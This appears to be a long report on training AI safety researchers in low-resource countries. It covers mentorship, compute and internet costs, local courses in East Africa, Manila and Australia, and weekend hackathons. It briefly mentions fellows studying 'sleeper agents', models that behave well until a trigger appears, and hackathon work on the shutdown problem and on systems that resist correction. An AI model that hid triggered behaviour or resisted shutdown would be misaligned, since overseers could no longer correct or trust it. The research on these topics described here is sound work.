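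Mentors commit 2 to 10 hours a week. The lower end comes to 26 hours over three months, enough for a weekly meeting and some reading but not for checking much code. SPAR looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow, so someone who completes a good fellowship and returns home could supervise others soon afterwards.

Demand has grown faster than the number of places. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, reported 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people, or about one applicant in twelve. Each mentor chooses applicants for a particular project and often has more strong candidates than places. Kairos gives no figures by country, so it is unclear how much of this remote supervision reaches low-resource settings.

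There is little evidence on whether students supervised remotely produce worse research than those supervised in person. The organisers in Chile knew few experienced people there, so they brought in online mentors from outside, whose help participants rated 4.4 out of 5. In Bogotá, three mentors in Europe were available online over the weekend, but the technical teams told the organiser that they deserved more support in the room. MATS Research's *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* states a preference for fellows who come to Berkeley or London, but allows exceptional candidates to take part remotely, case by case. A fair test would randomly assign each mentor's students to in-person or online supervision and compare the results.

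Employing a local research manager can make better use of a distant mentor's time. At MATS, research managers hold regular check-ins, help fellows whose projects have stalled and comment on research plans, while the mentor concentrates on the science. A good research manager need not be an outstanding researcher, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, but research managers are also hard to find. Kairos plans to hire some to support SPAR's less experienced mentors.

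The cooperative AI fellowship in Cape Town divided the work in a similar way in early 2026. Its mentors came from institutions such as Google DeepMind, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. Its budget on Manifund set aside 9% for research managers, or about $1,850 per fellow, but had no line for the mentors' time. The fellowship got that time, its scarcest input, for free through the Cooperative AI Foundation's network of researchers. A new group without such a partner would find this hard to copy.

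### What different kinds of research cost

Researchers can rent chips over the internet, so someone in Lusaka can use the same machines as someone in Berkeley at roughly the same price. Toolradar's *RunPod pricing* lists the rental company Runpod's starting prices in September 2026 as $0.44 an hour for an RTX 4090 gaming chip, and $1.89 for an A100 and $3.89 for an H100, which are data-centre chips. Runpod rents smaller chips from $0.27 an hour and bills by the second.

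*H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour for an H100, depending on the company, and cites a median near $3.39. The article appeared on the site of a company that rents out chips, but its median is close to Runpod's price.

To test a company's model, a researcher usually pays by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Some models cost many times more per token than others. The examples below assume an illustrative average of $10 per million tokens, not any company's actual price, and compare each cost with BAISH's $3,000 a month for a full-time post.

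| Type of research | Example | Cost | Share of one month's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability on a small open model | One RTX 4090 for a working month of 160 hours | $70 | 2% |
| Testing leading models with questions | 500 questions to 3 models, 20 times each, at 1,500 tokens an answer | $450 | 15% |
| Testing leading models as agents | 100 tasks, 3 models, 10 attempts each, at 200,000 tokens an attempt | $6,000 | 200% |
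| Small training experiment | One A100 for 20 runs of 10 hours | $378 | 13% |
| Larger training experiment | Eight H100s for 10 runs of 24 hours | $7,469 | 249% |

Interpretability is cheap because many of its methods work on small models with publicly downloadable weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. One of Nanda's exercises for beginners can be done on one cheap chip. The student feeds 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones to a small model such as GPT-2 Small and records the model's average internal activity for each group. The student then adds the difference between the two averages to the model's activity while it writes, and checks whether its answers become happier.

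Interpretability research on the largest open models costs far more. Running a model that needs eight H100s costs about $31 an hour at Runpod's price, or nearly $5,000 for the same working month.

Researchers can run simple tests on a company's model without owning any chips. Two of the three top entries in Chile tested the honesty of language models using paid access to OpenAI's models. Agents are much more expensive to test because they work through many steps and reread much of their earlier work at each one. At the same price per token, an agent that uses 200,000 tokens on a task costs over 130 times as much as a 1,500-token answer. Good research on agents also needs repeated attempts, since a model may behave badly in only one attempt out of ten.

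Training experiments vary most in cost. Adjusting a small existing model can cost less than $20 a run, while repeatedly training a larger one for a study can cost several months' pay. These figures cover only successful runs. A commenter on Nanda's guide pointed out that inexperienced people nearly always waste some of the money they spend on training, and that long runs leave time for fewer experiments. The commenter also noted that employers value experience of training a model on several chips at once. People who cannot afford such experiments therefore miss out on some research topics and some of the skills that would help them get a job.

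These shares would be higher for many students. Someone who lives on $600 a month would spend 12% of a month's income on the interpretability project, 75% on the simple tests and more than a year's income on the larger training experiment.

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, by Sarı, tracks the rental prices that 75 providers advertise. The median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. The chips on offer change from month to month, so the medians do not measure the price of a fixed product. But they suggest that working with the latest hardware has become more expensive, while the cost of working on older, smaller models has stayed low.

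### Data, connections and power cuts

Renting a chip abroad still requires an internet connection. In 2025, 36% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with 74% worldwide, according to International Telecommunication Union figures that Agbeyangi and Lukose collected. Access varied widely by country, with 92% of people online in Morocco, about 80% in South Africa, 48% in Kenya and 46% in Nigeria.

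A computer science student at a good university in Nairobi almost certainly has some kind of internet access, whatever the national average, so price and reliability matter more to that student. Across Africa, one gigabyte of mobile data costs about 5% of average monthly income per person, more than double the 2% target set by the United Nations' Broadband Commission. The median broadband speed was 8.2 megabits per second in the World Bank's figures for 2022.

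A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. At that speed, downloading it would take over four hours, and at the average price for a single gigabyte, the data would cost 80% of an average month's income. Larger data packages are usually cheaper per gigabyte, but a student would still do better to download the model straight to the rented machine and send only code and results over the home connection. Video calls with a remote supervisor have to use the home connection. An hour-long call uses very roughly a gigabyte, so four weekly meetings could cost a fifth of an average month's income.

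Power cuts are a daily problem in much of West and Central Africa, while North Africa and Kenya have relatively stable grids. South Africa has a history of scheduled blackouts. A researcher can lose money in a power cut even when renting a chip in another country, because the rental company keeps charging until the customer shuts the machine down. An H100 chip left running through a ten-hour cut costs $39 at Runpod's price. A script can stop the machine automatically, but a beginner has to know to write one.

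Agbeyangi and Lukose regard the shortage of data centres as the main obstacle to AI in Africa. They cite an industry list of about 256 on the continent, compared with 540 in the United Kingdom. Another of their sources counts just over 140, probably because it covers only the larger commercial centres. Africa has less than 1% of the world's capacity on either count. The shortage matters a great deal to companies that want to run AI services for local customers, but less to a safety researcher, who loses little by running an experiment in Frankfurt instead of Lagos. It becomes a serious problem when a project uses data that is not allowed to leave the country, such as medical records.

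Bogotá's hackathon had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Participants paid for their own data and chips because the venue's internet was unreliable and the organiser had obtained no free credits. Renting an RTX 4090 for each of the 11 teams for the full 48 hours would have cost about $230, or 7% of the event's spending, which the organiser could easily have budgeted for.

### Restricted models and the English language

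Some models are out of reach even for researchers who can pay. AI4GS points out that private companies decide who gets access to their models, when, and to which version, and outsiders often cannot see how they decide. A company might not sell in some countries, might accept only certain bank cards, or might reserve a model for approved organisations. An informal group with no legal entity will find it hard to apply for approval. Researchers without access can ask a partner elsewhere to run the tests or can switch to an open model, but a finding about an open model may not hold for the restricted one.

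Researchers outside the leading AI companies also cannot study how to put safety methods into commercial products, according to MATS Research, and the companies usually give this work to engineers they already employ. The work involves making a model less harmful without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Independent researchers in London and Dhaka are equally excluded, but those in London can apply to several of these companies without moving.

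Most courses and papers are in English. AI4GS says this restricts participation, particularly for people outside universities, but does not measure the effect. The organisers in Chile wrote their hackathon's problem descriptions in Spanish, and Bogotá's website was bilingual. AI translation has made this kind of work much cheaper since 2023, but it helps less when someone is talking live with a mentor or has to defend a result to English-speaking reviewers.

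Testing models in African languages is one of the few technical subjects in which a group in Kano or Addis Ababa is better equipped than one in Berkeley. People in Africa speak more than 2,000 languages, and models perform worse in many of them than in English. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Hausa or Amharic, and a team without speakers of those languages cannot judge the answers properly. Such tests need only paid access to a model and people who know the language.

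Masakhane, a volunteer network that began in 2018, shows that people can build technical expertise with little money. Agbeyangi and Lukose report that it has produced more than 400 models and 20 datasets for African languages and trained over 100 data scientists, mostly outside well-funded institutions. The Gates Foundation, Google.org and Microsoft now support related work with money and computing power. Masakhane works on language technology rather than AI safety, but its members learned many of the same skills.

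### How much compute limits the work

Cape Town's fellowship planned to spend $20,500 on each fellow. Compute made up 2% of this, or about $410, and stipends 46%, or about $9,430. Renting an RTX 4090 for every working hour of the three months would have cost around $230, so $410 was enough for interpretability on small models. The same $410 would have paid for about 105 hours on one H100, or 13 hours on a machine with eight.

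Compute made up about 2% of the budget, a third of the 6% held in reserve. The real amount of compute was probably higher, because Lambda also provided some. The subject was how AI systems and people cooperate, and research on this often requires many conversations between models but little training.

MATS gives its fellows far more for compute. In summer 2026 each fellow had a compute budget of $12,000 for 12 weeks, less than the $15,000 stipend. By autumn the stipend was still $5,000 a month, but the compute budget had risen to $8,000 a month, or about $18,000 over the ten-week programme. That is about 45 times Cape Town's figure. These budgets are spending limits, and some fellows may use only a fraction.

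A fellow with $410 can study small models, run simple tests on commercial ones and carry out a few small training experiments, but cannot test agents at length, compare several ways of training a mid-sized model, or study the inner workings of the largest open models for more than a day or two. These excluded topics include much of the work closest to how companies now build and use AI. Kairos has decided that SPAR, the largest remote programme, should no longer try to keep compute costs low, which suggests that tight budgets were a drawback there too.

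For a first project, though, compute is rarely the main obstacle. An average BlueDot Rapid Grant would pay for more than 700 hours on an H100 at Runpod's price. Where BlueDot cannot send money, a funder could give out compute credits instead, but there is no comparable way to supply experienced supervisors in large numbers.

Open models have made compute less of a barrier, because a researcher in any country can study them without permission on a chip that rents for less than a dollar an hour. The effect of AI research assistants on supervision is harder to judge. In his September 2025 guide, Nanda thought his MATS fellows from six months earlier had been strikingly better than those from a year earlier, and he credited better AI tools with a good part of the improvement. He recommended using the tools to learn techniques, write code, search the literature and criticise drafts, all of which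 a student can do without a mentor. Because models tend to flatter, he suggested presenting one's own work as somebody else's and asking what was wrong with it.

Hiring managers who spoke to MATS Research at about the same time were less encouraging. They said senior engineers got more out of AI tools than junior ones because they could tell when the code was badly designed. Juniors often accepted bad code and produced programs that someone had to rewrite. If that is still true, AI assistants help most where experienced people already work, and they widen the gap with places that have none. Models have improved a lot since both accounts, and a stronger assistant may catch more of a beginner's mistakes. But employers also expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, so beginners may struggle to find paid research work even if AI makes research easier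 to learn.

AI assistants also increase the need for money. A researcher who can afford to run twenty agents at once can try more ideas in a week than one who can afford only one subscription. The Bogotá organiser spent $329 on AI tools for one event, more than four times the cost of the month of interpretability work in the table.

An AI assistant also cannot give a student a reference that a hiring manager will trust. Nanda thinks published work can make up for this, because people in the field care about a good paper whether its author is at a prestigious university or works alone. The employers MATS Research interviewed were less sure, because they learned more from having worked with someone than from that person's publications.

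## Local courses and part-time training

A course needs much less of an experienced researcher's time than a supervised project, because someone else has already written the material. A local group can therefore run a course before it has senior people.

### What a course consists of and what it costs

Most local courses borrow their curriculum. Introductory courses usually follow BlueDot Impact's model, in which participants read set texts each week and discuss them in a small group. The Dubai course in AI Safety UAE's *Literacy Working Group* used the AI Safety Atlas, a free textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, over eight weeks with at most ten people. In 2025 AI Safety South Africa offered twelve-week courses on alignment and on governance, online and in four cities.

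For technical skills, groups turn to the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a five-week full-time programme in Britain that consists largely of programming exercises. Participants build language models, study their internal calculations, train systems using rewards, and write tests of how models behave. A local version adds a weekly meeting with a leader and a final project that graduates can show when they apply to their next programme.

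*Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, a 2024 appeal by Kyriacos, gives one of the more detailed budgets, for a 13-week course for 25 people in Australia and New Zealand. The ARENA material was free. Of the $14,901 total, 40% was for teaching assistants, 23% for room hire, 21% for food and 16% for computing power. Computing power came to just under $100 a person. The budget did not include the organisers' time.

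Some of these costs are easy to avoid. The Australian team got its rooms for free, and a course can do without lunch. Teaching costs are harder to cut, and courses usually run short of teachers first. An introductory course needs volunteers who can lead a weekly discussion for two or three months. A technical course needs someone who can find and explain mistakes in students' code. In August 2026 TARA (2026) was advertising for teachers who had completed most or all of the ARENA curriculum, at A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week. That comes to A$14,560 over 14 weeks, or roughly US$9,500, which is about what BAISH budgeted for a full-time organiser over the same period. A remote teacher costs as much for a class in Manila as for one in Melbourne, so low local prices do little to reduce teaching costs.

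### East Africa: a course with no outside money

AI Safety East Africa taught technical safety and governance in 2025 without external funding. Its co-founders paid the costs, and facilitators from Kenya, Nigeria and Sudan led the groups. In an appeal on Manifund, AI Safety East Africa reports more than 150 applications from across the region. It admitted 40 people in four cohorts, and 22 finished with a certificate.

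The organisers say they turned people away because they had too few volunteers and facilitators. With ten people per cohort, admitting every applicant would have taken at least fifteen cohorts. Each new cohort needs another facilitator, even when the curriculum is free.

Participants also started several technical and governance projects that the organisers considered promising. Nobody had the time or money to help finish them, so they went into a backlog. The group asked for $500 to keep its communication tools and administration going, or up to $5,000 to complete the projects, give small research grants and hold workshops. An average BlueDot Rapid Grant would cover more than half of the larger sum. Even $5,000 would not pay for a permanent post, so the next year's course would still depend on volunteers.

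The appeal does not explain why 18 people dropped out, and it contains no information about what the 22 graduates did next.

### Manila: a small course with paid staff

WhiteBox Research, founded in Manila in August 2023, admitted far fewer people and paid its staff. It taught only interpretability, because the founders hoped a narrow subject would let beginners go deeper than they could on a general course, and because experiments in this area give quick feedback. The programme was called a fellowship but was closer to a part-time course, taking 10 to 15 hours a week and paying about $178 on completion.

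WhiteBox Research accepted 13 of its 53 applicants after a three-stage selection. Applicants first solved visual puzzles and wrote essays about alignment texts, then tackled programming problems that were hard even with GPT-4's help, and finally had an interview. Those accepted had an average age of 21, and one had won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics. Because they had little experience, WhiteBox expected to spend more of the two-month training phase on basics than ARENA does and to leave much of the interpretability material for later.

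Ten of the 13 went on to a three-month research phase in June 2024. Renan Araujo, who had made the first grant of $12,000, had predicted that finding experienced mentors would be the main challenge. That spring WhiteBox was still looking for two to four mentors to meet one or two fellows online for about 45 minutes a week, or less than ten hours over three months, and it found three. According to WhiteBox Research, six fellows worked alone on open problems from a list by Neel Nanda, and two joined a project at Apart Research, an organisation that runs AI safety hackathons. The other two studied "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular trigger appears.

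WhiteBox raised $72,490 in late 2023, almost $5,600 for each person it admitted. It spent 71% of its Manifund money on salaries. Even with paid staff, the team was fragile. One of the three co-founders left within months because of health problems, and Kyle Reynoso, the part-time teaching assistant, took on more of the work.

WhiteBox asked for $136,240 for its second cohort, or $86,400 for a smaller version. The Long-Term Future Fund granted $93,200 in September 2024, according to Tan, another co-founder, and the cohort went ahead on the smaller plan. Tan's final report on Manifund lists the spending and defers the results to a separate retrospective.

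Reynoso, a teacher at WhiteBox, made one of the clearest career changes to come out of it. He wrote in 2024 that working there had led him to spend considerable time on technical safety research, which he would not have done otherwise. He became WhiteBox's learning director and then a research fellow at Pivotal Research. This single case suggests that a paid teaching post can itself be a useful step in the talent pipeline.

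Some of the people involved have since helped to start AI Safety Diliman, a group based at the University of the Philippines. It has support from Kairos and uses a charity in Berkeley as its fiscal sponsor. Reynoso and Lexley Villasis, the group's president, spoke at its *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, which 25 people attended. The two had won a hackathon in 2024 with one of WhiteBox's fellows.

### TARA: fourteen Saturdays alongside a job

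The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) began in Sydney and Melbourne in March 2025. Its organisers wanted to reach good programmers who could not leave a job or family for a full-time course overseas. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* is the organisers' report on that first round.

Participants met in person every Saturday from 9:30 to 5:00. After an hour's lecture, they worked through ARENA exercises in pairs, with a different partner each week. One teaching assistant helped both cities online. Participants also studied for an average of 3 hours and 25 minutes during the week. At this pace, each day of the ARENA curriculum took a week. The full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks, so the organisers left parts out, including reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it). The last three weeks were for projects.

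TARA's organisers took several steps to reduce dropout, including charging each participant a deposit of A$150. Participants got A$165 back if they attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and completed a project. Of 46 applicants, 21 got a place and 19 finished, a completion rate of 90%. Participants put their chance of finishing the ARENA curriculum alone at 42% on average. The difference suggests that the meetings helped, although 42% is a guess and TARA covered only part of the curriculum.

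The course cost A$18,880, or A$899 (about US$590) per participant. Most of the costs were fixed, so one more student would have added only A$382. The A$899 excludes the organisers' pay, because they were volunteers or had salaries from other grants. After a reader's comment, they added a note to their report that the cost would otherwise have been much higher. The excluded pay explains much of the difference from WhiteBox, whose figure of $5,600 covers staff salaries and a longer programme.

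In 2026 TARA expanded beyond Australia. Kyriacos reported that it had accepted about 75 people for its first round, in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo and Singapore. Only Manila is in a low- or middle-income country. According to its announcement, TARA planned for each assistant to teach about 26 people in two cities. Nine places were still open after the original deadline, so in some cities the course was short of suitable applicants as well as teachers.

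TARA does not appear to have published results by city. For its second round of 2026, it considered twelve cities, including Manila, Bangalore, Delhi and Hyderabad, and planned to choose those with the most and strongest applicants. This is a sensible way to fill a class, but it favours cities where an active group can already publicise the course. Completion rates and participants' later careers in Manila and the Indian cities would be the first direct evidence of whether the format works as well in poorer countries.

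### What nine out of fifteen means

In its call for the second round, TARA states that 60% of surveyed 2025 graduates obtained a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. That is nine of the 15 people it tracked, out of 19 graduates. The rate for all 19 was between 47%, if none of the other four found a position, and 68%, if all four did. It is probably nearer the lower end, because people with good news are more likely to answer a survey. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate is wide, from about 36% to 80%.

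Before the course, Kyriacos set a target of more than half moving into AI safety roles within 12 months. The 60% figure counts fellowships as well as roles, so it does not show whether TARA met that target. At six months, according to TARA, 29% had moved into roles and 29% had won places on further programmes such as SPAR, which is also part-time. Three of the first roles that graduates found were part-time too.

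Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how many participants would have made the move anyway, especially since some were already machine-learning researchers. The 25 rejected applicants would be a useful comparison, although they were presumably weaker candidates. The course could account for much more of the participants' success if 20% of the rejected applicants had also found a role or fellowship within a year than if 50% had.

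Ryan Kidd, who funded the first round, noted in a comment on Kyriacos's appeal that Australians can get American and British work visas relatively easily and so can move to the San Francisco Bay Area or London. MATS had already accepted about twelve Australians. Equally skilled graduates in Manila and many other places would find it harder to take jobs abroad, so TARA's Australian results probably overstate what the same course would achieve in Manila.

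### Where each course loses people

| | AI Safety East Africa, 2025 | WhiteBox, first cohort, 2024 | TARA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | More than 150 | 53 | 46 |
| Admitted | 40 (under 27%) | 13 (25%) | 21 (46%) |
| Completed the course or training phase | 22 (55% of those admitted) | 10 went on to research (77%) | 19 (90%) |
| Completed, as a share of applicants | Under 15% | 19% | 41% |
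| Known next steps | None reported | 5 invited to a research programme | 9 of 15 tracked |

The East African course turned away at least 110 applicants, and 18 of the 40 people it admitted later dropped out. Some of the 110 may have been unsuitable, but the organisers say they limited places because they lacked capacity. Adding facilitators would therefore probably have produced more graduates than raising the completion rate. Even with TARA's 90% completion rate, the course would have had only 14 more graduates.

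The completion rates measure slightly different things. WhiteBox's 77% is the share who went on from training to research. Its organisers aimed for at least seven of those ten people to finish the research phase. If exactly seven did, 54% of those admitted completed the whole five months, about the same as in East Africa.

Other differences make it hard to say which course was better run. TARA's participants met in person, had paid a deposit, and lived in a rich country with reliable power and internet. The East African participants lived in several countries, one of them at war, and had volunteer teachers. AI Safety Collab's organisers reported 63% completion in earlier rounds of their introductory course, so 55% is not unusually low. A deposit might help, but TARA's A$150 is a large sum in much of East Africa and could exclude the people the course is for. A smaller deposit, or a payment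 on completion like WhiteBox's, would be easier to copy.

### High ratings and missing next steps

Participants liked both of the courses that published ratings. WhiteBox's training phase scored 9.5 out of 10 for how likely participants were to recommend it, and TARA scored 9.43. These scores can help organisers improve a course, but they are weak evidence about participants' later careers. People who drop out often don't answer the survey, and those who stay are rating the teaching, the company and the organisation of a free course. Their job prospects depend on openings, visas and references, which they know little about on the last day.

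Even with a score of 9.5, WhiteBox Research thought there was a real chance that none of its fellows would advance because of the training. In July 2024, it gave a 75% chance that at least one fellow would win a half-time or longer safety fellowship, role or grant by the end of the year that they would not have won otherwise. The forecast had been 52% until Apart Research invited five fellows to join its research programme.

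Surveys about motivation have a similar weakness. In TARA's first report, 15 of 19 graduates (79%) were more motivated to work in AI safety than before. A later announcement gave the share as 89%. It also said that 94% would recommend the programme, which looks like the average score of 9.43 converted into a percentage of people. A class could average 9.43 even if all, or nearly all, of its members would recommend the course.

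TARA's organisers admit that they gave graduates too little support after the course and should have guided them towards more concrete next steps. They had useful places to send people, but such places are scarce everywhere. BlueDot plans to teach 100,000 people over four and a half years, or about 22,000 a year, while research fellowships may train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. At those rates, about ten people would start a course for each one who finishes a fellowship, though many of those taking an introductory course will not want to become researchers.

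Regional places are even scarcer. The fellowship in Cape Town had ten places and accepted about one applicant in a hundred, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. If all 22 East African graduates had applied with average chances, the probability that at least one got in would have been only about one in five.

No survey seems to have followed graduates who found no next step, so the effects on them are partly inferred. Technical skills fade without practice, and an unfinished project adds little to an application. Graduates who drift away also can't lead the local group's next cohort. Part-time courses limit the harm, because a software engineer who spends 14 Saturdays on TARA still has a job afterwards, whereas someone who resigned for a full-time course might not.

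Organisers have tried or considered some inexpensive remedies. WhiteBox rented an office where past fellows could keep working until May 2025, and it considered directing some of them to SPAR. TARA's organisers considered giving participants pre-scoped projects, which would be easier to finish. An organiser could also delay admitting a new cohort until the previous one had completed its projects, although this would be hard to justify to 110 people on a waiting list.

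Graduates of policy courses may have more to do at home. Safe AI Philippines' *Building compute governance capacity for the Philippines' Pax Silica hub* describes people from its career courses who wrote for local newspapers and worked with think tanks and government agencies. One got the phrase "catastrophic AI risk" into a House of Representatives resolution, which the group says was a first. These examples come from a funding appeal that does not say how many other graduates there were. Still, a Filipino policy graduate can advise a Philippine legislator without winning a place abroad. Earning a living from this work may be harder. Safe AI Philippines relies on volunteers, and most of the $10,000 to $50,000 it was seeking would pay for more of their time.

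### Adapting the material, and the risk of diluting it

The technical exercises need little adaptation. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, works the same way in Manila as in London, and TARA uses the ARENA curriculum in every city. Language is a smaller problem in the Philippines than in much of Latin America, and WhiteBox's founders chose Manila partly because people there speak English. Introductory and governance courses need more adaptation because participants want to know how AI will affect their own country.

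AI Safety Diliman starts from the fact that the Philippines imports its AI. Its introductory talk used biased hiring software, election deepfakes and content moderation that misses local context as examples. The group then ran a ten-week governance course, and Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance at AI Safety Diliman* (2026) describes three of the final projects:

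- One tested whether language models take sides on the impeachment of Sara Duterte, the country's vice-president, and whether the answers change with the wording and language of the question.
- Another brought outsourcing workers together to discuss how AI was changing their targets and how employers monitored them.
- A third looked at how a country that mostly uses foreign AI could turn general safety principles into enforceable law.

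African organisers have made similar choices. The organiser in *Building AI Safety Capacity in Zambia* taught that AI safety includes public policy, ethics and standards as well as technical research, and stressed African participation. AI Safety South Africa's *Reading Group & Discussion* describes the effect of AI on the Global South as a common concern among its members. The group has also offered a ten-week course on the economic impact of AI.

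The objection is that these topics dilute the subject. Someone could finish an "AI safety" course having studied call centres and deepfakes, but still not know why a highly capable system might resist correction or how to test for it. If local courses compete for few teachers and small grants, teaching employment policy leaves less time for alignment. Funders who care mainly about catastrophic risks may also end up paying for teaching on other subjects.

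Organisers have debated for some time whether AI safety should focus on extinction or on a spectrum of risks. DOST-ASTI's *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents virtual roundtable on Asia's perspective* (2024) announced the Manila Roundtable, an online discussion of this question. WhiteBox, which taught one of the narrowest technical curricula in the region, supported the event.

Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, expect the risks of advanced AI to fall disproportionately on Africa and argue that the region needs its own experts. On this view, a course that teaches officials in Lusaka how to respond to a dangerous model is safety training, even if none of them ever develops a model.

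Local topics can also teach general skills. The Duterte project required students to vary a prompt, compare answers across languages and judge whether the model was consistent. Safety researchers do the same when they test models for more serious failures. The results can also matter to developers elsewhere. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that a 2026 exercise with participants from 14 countries found inadequate protection against data leaks across languages.

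This defence works better for some projects than for others. Testing a model in Tagalog is close to mainstream safety research, whereas a workshop on productivity targets in call centres is labour policy, valuable as it may be. AI Safety Diliman addresses this by offering two pathways, one on governance for countries that mainly use AI and one on working with AI safety institutions around the world. Separating them shows participants and funders what they are getting, but it requires more teachers.

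In an appeal on Manifund, a core member of AI Safety Diliman points out that introductory courses such as BlueDot's cover the main open problems but don't examine how the field's founding arguments have held up after a decade of progress. The organiser had seen policy work based on premises that researchers had since revised or abandoned. A local group that copies a curriculum needs someone who follows the research closely enough to notice when the material is out of date, and such people are as hard to find as teachers.

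## Weekend hackathons

A hackathon needs mentors for only a weekend, rather than the two or three months that a course requires of its teachers. In about 48 hours, small teams choose a problem and write a short research report, which judges then score. Beginners find out quickly whether they enjoy research. Because the judges see finished work, a hackathon can also draw attention to capable people in cities where nobody has the contacts to recommend them.

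### How the format works

Apart Research has run AI safety hackathons since November 2022. People can take part online or at sites opened by local groups. Electric Sheep & Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, the announcement for the Bengaluru site of a June 2026 event, describes how each team chose a track for its region and used background material to narrow it to a specific problem. The team then built a tool, a test of a model, a policy analysis or other research, and submitted a four-to-eight-page report on its approach, results and implications. Judges from AI safety organisations, universities and policy institutions in the region reviewed the reports.

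Apart Research provided the platform, the judging and the prizes. Local volunteers found a venue and participants, and usually speakers and mentors too. A local group could therefore start a new site without designing a competition or raising prize money. In November 2025, Apart estimated that a hackathon for 300 or more people cost it about $12,500, or at most $42 a person. It thought it could take two or three times as many people for little more.

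### Apart's selection and record

Apart uses its hackathons as the first stage of a longer selection process. Promising teams move on to the Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning a weekend idea into a research proposal. The best teams then join a remote fellowship of four to six months, where they aim to produce a conference paper. At each stage, Apart selects people mainly on the work they have just produced and gives little weight to their degrees or previous employers. It deliberately admits many people to the hackathons and advances only a few, reasoning that those who leave after the weekend still have a report and some research experience.

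Assessing candidates through hackathons suits low-resource settings, where good candidates often lack a reference that a safety organisation would trust. It is probably less reliable than it was in 2023, though. A team can now have AI agents write much of its code and text, so a polished report is weaker evidence of the members' own ability.

By early 2024, Apart had run 19 hackathons, with 1,248 participants and 209 projects. By November 2025, according to Apart Research, the totals were:

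- 45 hackathons with more than 5,000 participants
- 485 research reports
- 105 fellows, who had produced 22 peer-reviewed publications
- 30 placements at more than 20 organisations

About 2% of participants therefore became fellows, and there was about one placement for every 170 participants. There were about ten participants per report, far more than are usually on a team, so many people apparently sign up and submit nothing. For example, a hackathon on systems of several interacting AIs drew more than 150 sign-ups and 21 submissions.

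Apart put its average cost at $1,000 per Studio participant and $5,000 per fellow. If those figures and the $12,500 per hackathon had applied throughout, all the work on record would have cost about $1.1 million, or $38,000 per placement. This rough estimate credits Apart with every placement. Some alumni say the programme made the difference. Sami Jawhar joined METR, an organisation that tests AI models, largely because of a hackathon project, and Luke Marks thought the fellowship had saved him 1.5 to 2 years. Apart chose these examples for a funding appeal, and it has published no comparison with similar applicants it turned down.

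There is also little information about particular places. Apart Research admits that it used to collect only limited data on people at local sites. Organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had told it about several career changes, but Apart gives no figures by country. It has had sites in India, Vietnam, Brazil and Kenya since at least 2023, so it could in principle now find out what happened to a few hundred people there.

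### Chile's "Thinkathon" of 2023

In February 2023, a new student group at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile held what was probably the first AI safety hackathon in South America. The organisers called it a "Thinkathon" to attract people who didn't program. Forty people came in person and ten joined online. They worked together for two days, then had two more days to finish their proposals from home. More than half were about to start their first year at university, and 76% had never heard of AI safety.

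The teams submitted 13 proposals. Seven were about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads it to do the wrong thing in new situations. Two were about the shutdown problem, how to build a capable system that won't resist being switched off. Both problems came from an international prize competition, and the nine proposals about them earned only second place. Two teams tested the honesty of language models, and they came first and third. With so few entries this could be luck, but a question that a team can answer by running tests fits a weekend much better than an open theoretical problem does.

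Food cost about $20 a person, and student organisations covered most of the prizes, worth another $15 a person. The university could not host the event after all, so the organisers had to find two free venues within days.

In a survey with 26 responses, participants reported a moderate increase in their interest in working on AI safety. The survey asked them after the event to recall how interested they had been before it, which tends to exaggerate change. The group had planned the hackathon as a way into its introductory course, but it opened applications for the course much later than intended. It does not appear to have published how many participants enrolled.

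### Seventeen sites in June 2026

The Global South AI Safety Hackathon ran from 19 to 21 June 2026, with support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. It had 17 sites across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Participants submitted 216 reports, nearly half as many as Apart had collected in the previous three years. Teams in the site cities wrote about 130 of them, and people elsewhere wrote the rest.

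The sites shared little beyond the platform and the deadline. In Lusaka, the group met in a library and welcomed people new to AI safety (Apart Research, *Global South AI Safety Hackathon Lusaka*). The Bolivian site planned to stream Apart's talks and mentoring sessions (Apart Research, *Apart Global South AI Safety Hackathon*), so its participants would have depended on remote help. The organisers in Colombia and Mexico gave the most detailed accounts.

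Bogotá's application form asked the 179 applicants which specific problem they wanted to work on and how they would start. The organiser, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, gave priority to people who had already engaged with AI safety. The site had roughly 40 places, but the organiser accepted about 60 people because some probably wouldn't come. On the Friday, 33 arrived. By Sunday, 24 were still working, and 25 people put their names to the site's 11 reports.

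The site was a large rented house where participants from other cities could sleep. Apart paid about $3,030 of the event's $3,430 cost. Nearly half of the total went on seven catered meals, while the house cost only $528. LinkedIn advertisements costing about $180 brought in one application. Nearly all the others came from messages to WhatsApp groups, professors and local technology communities. AI agents found many of these contacts and drafted many of the messages.

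Mexico's organisers spent three months preparing their event in two cities, Mérida and Guadalajara. AI Safety México's *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* reports that 106 people registered and 65 took part, three of them online. Most were students or people early in their careers, from two partner universities. None had published or done research in AI safety before. Universities and the Jalisco state government provided the venues free, which helped keep the cost to about $35 a head. In Bogotá, catering alone cost $48 a head.

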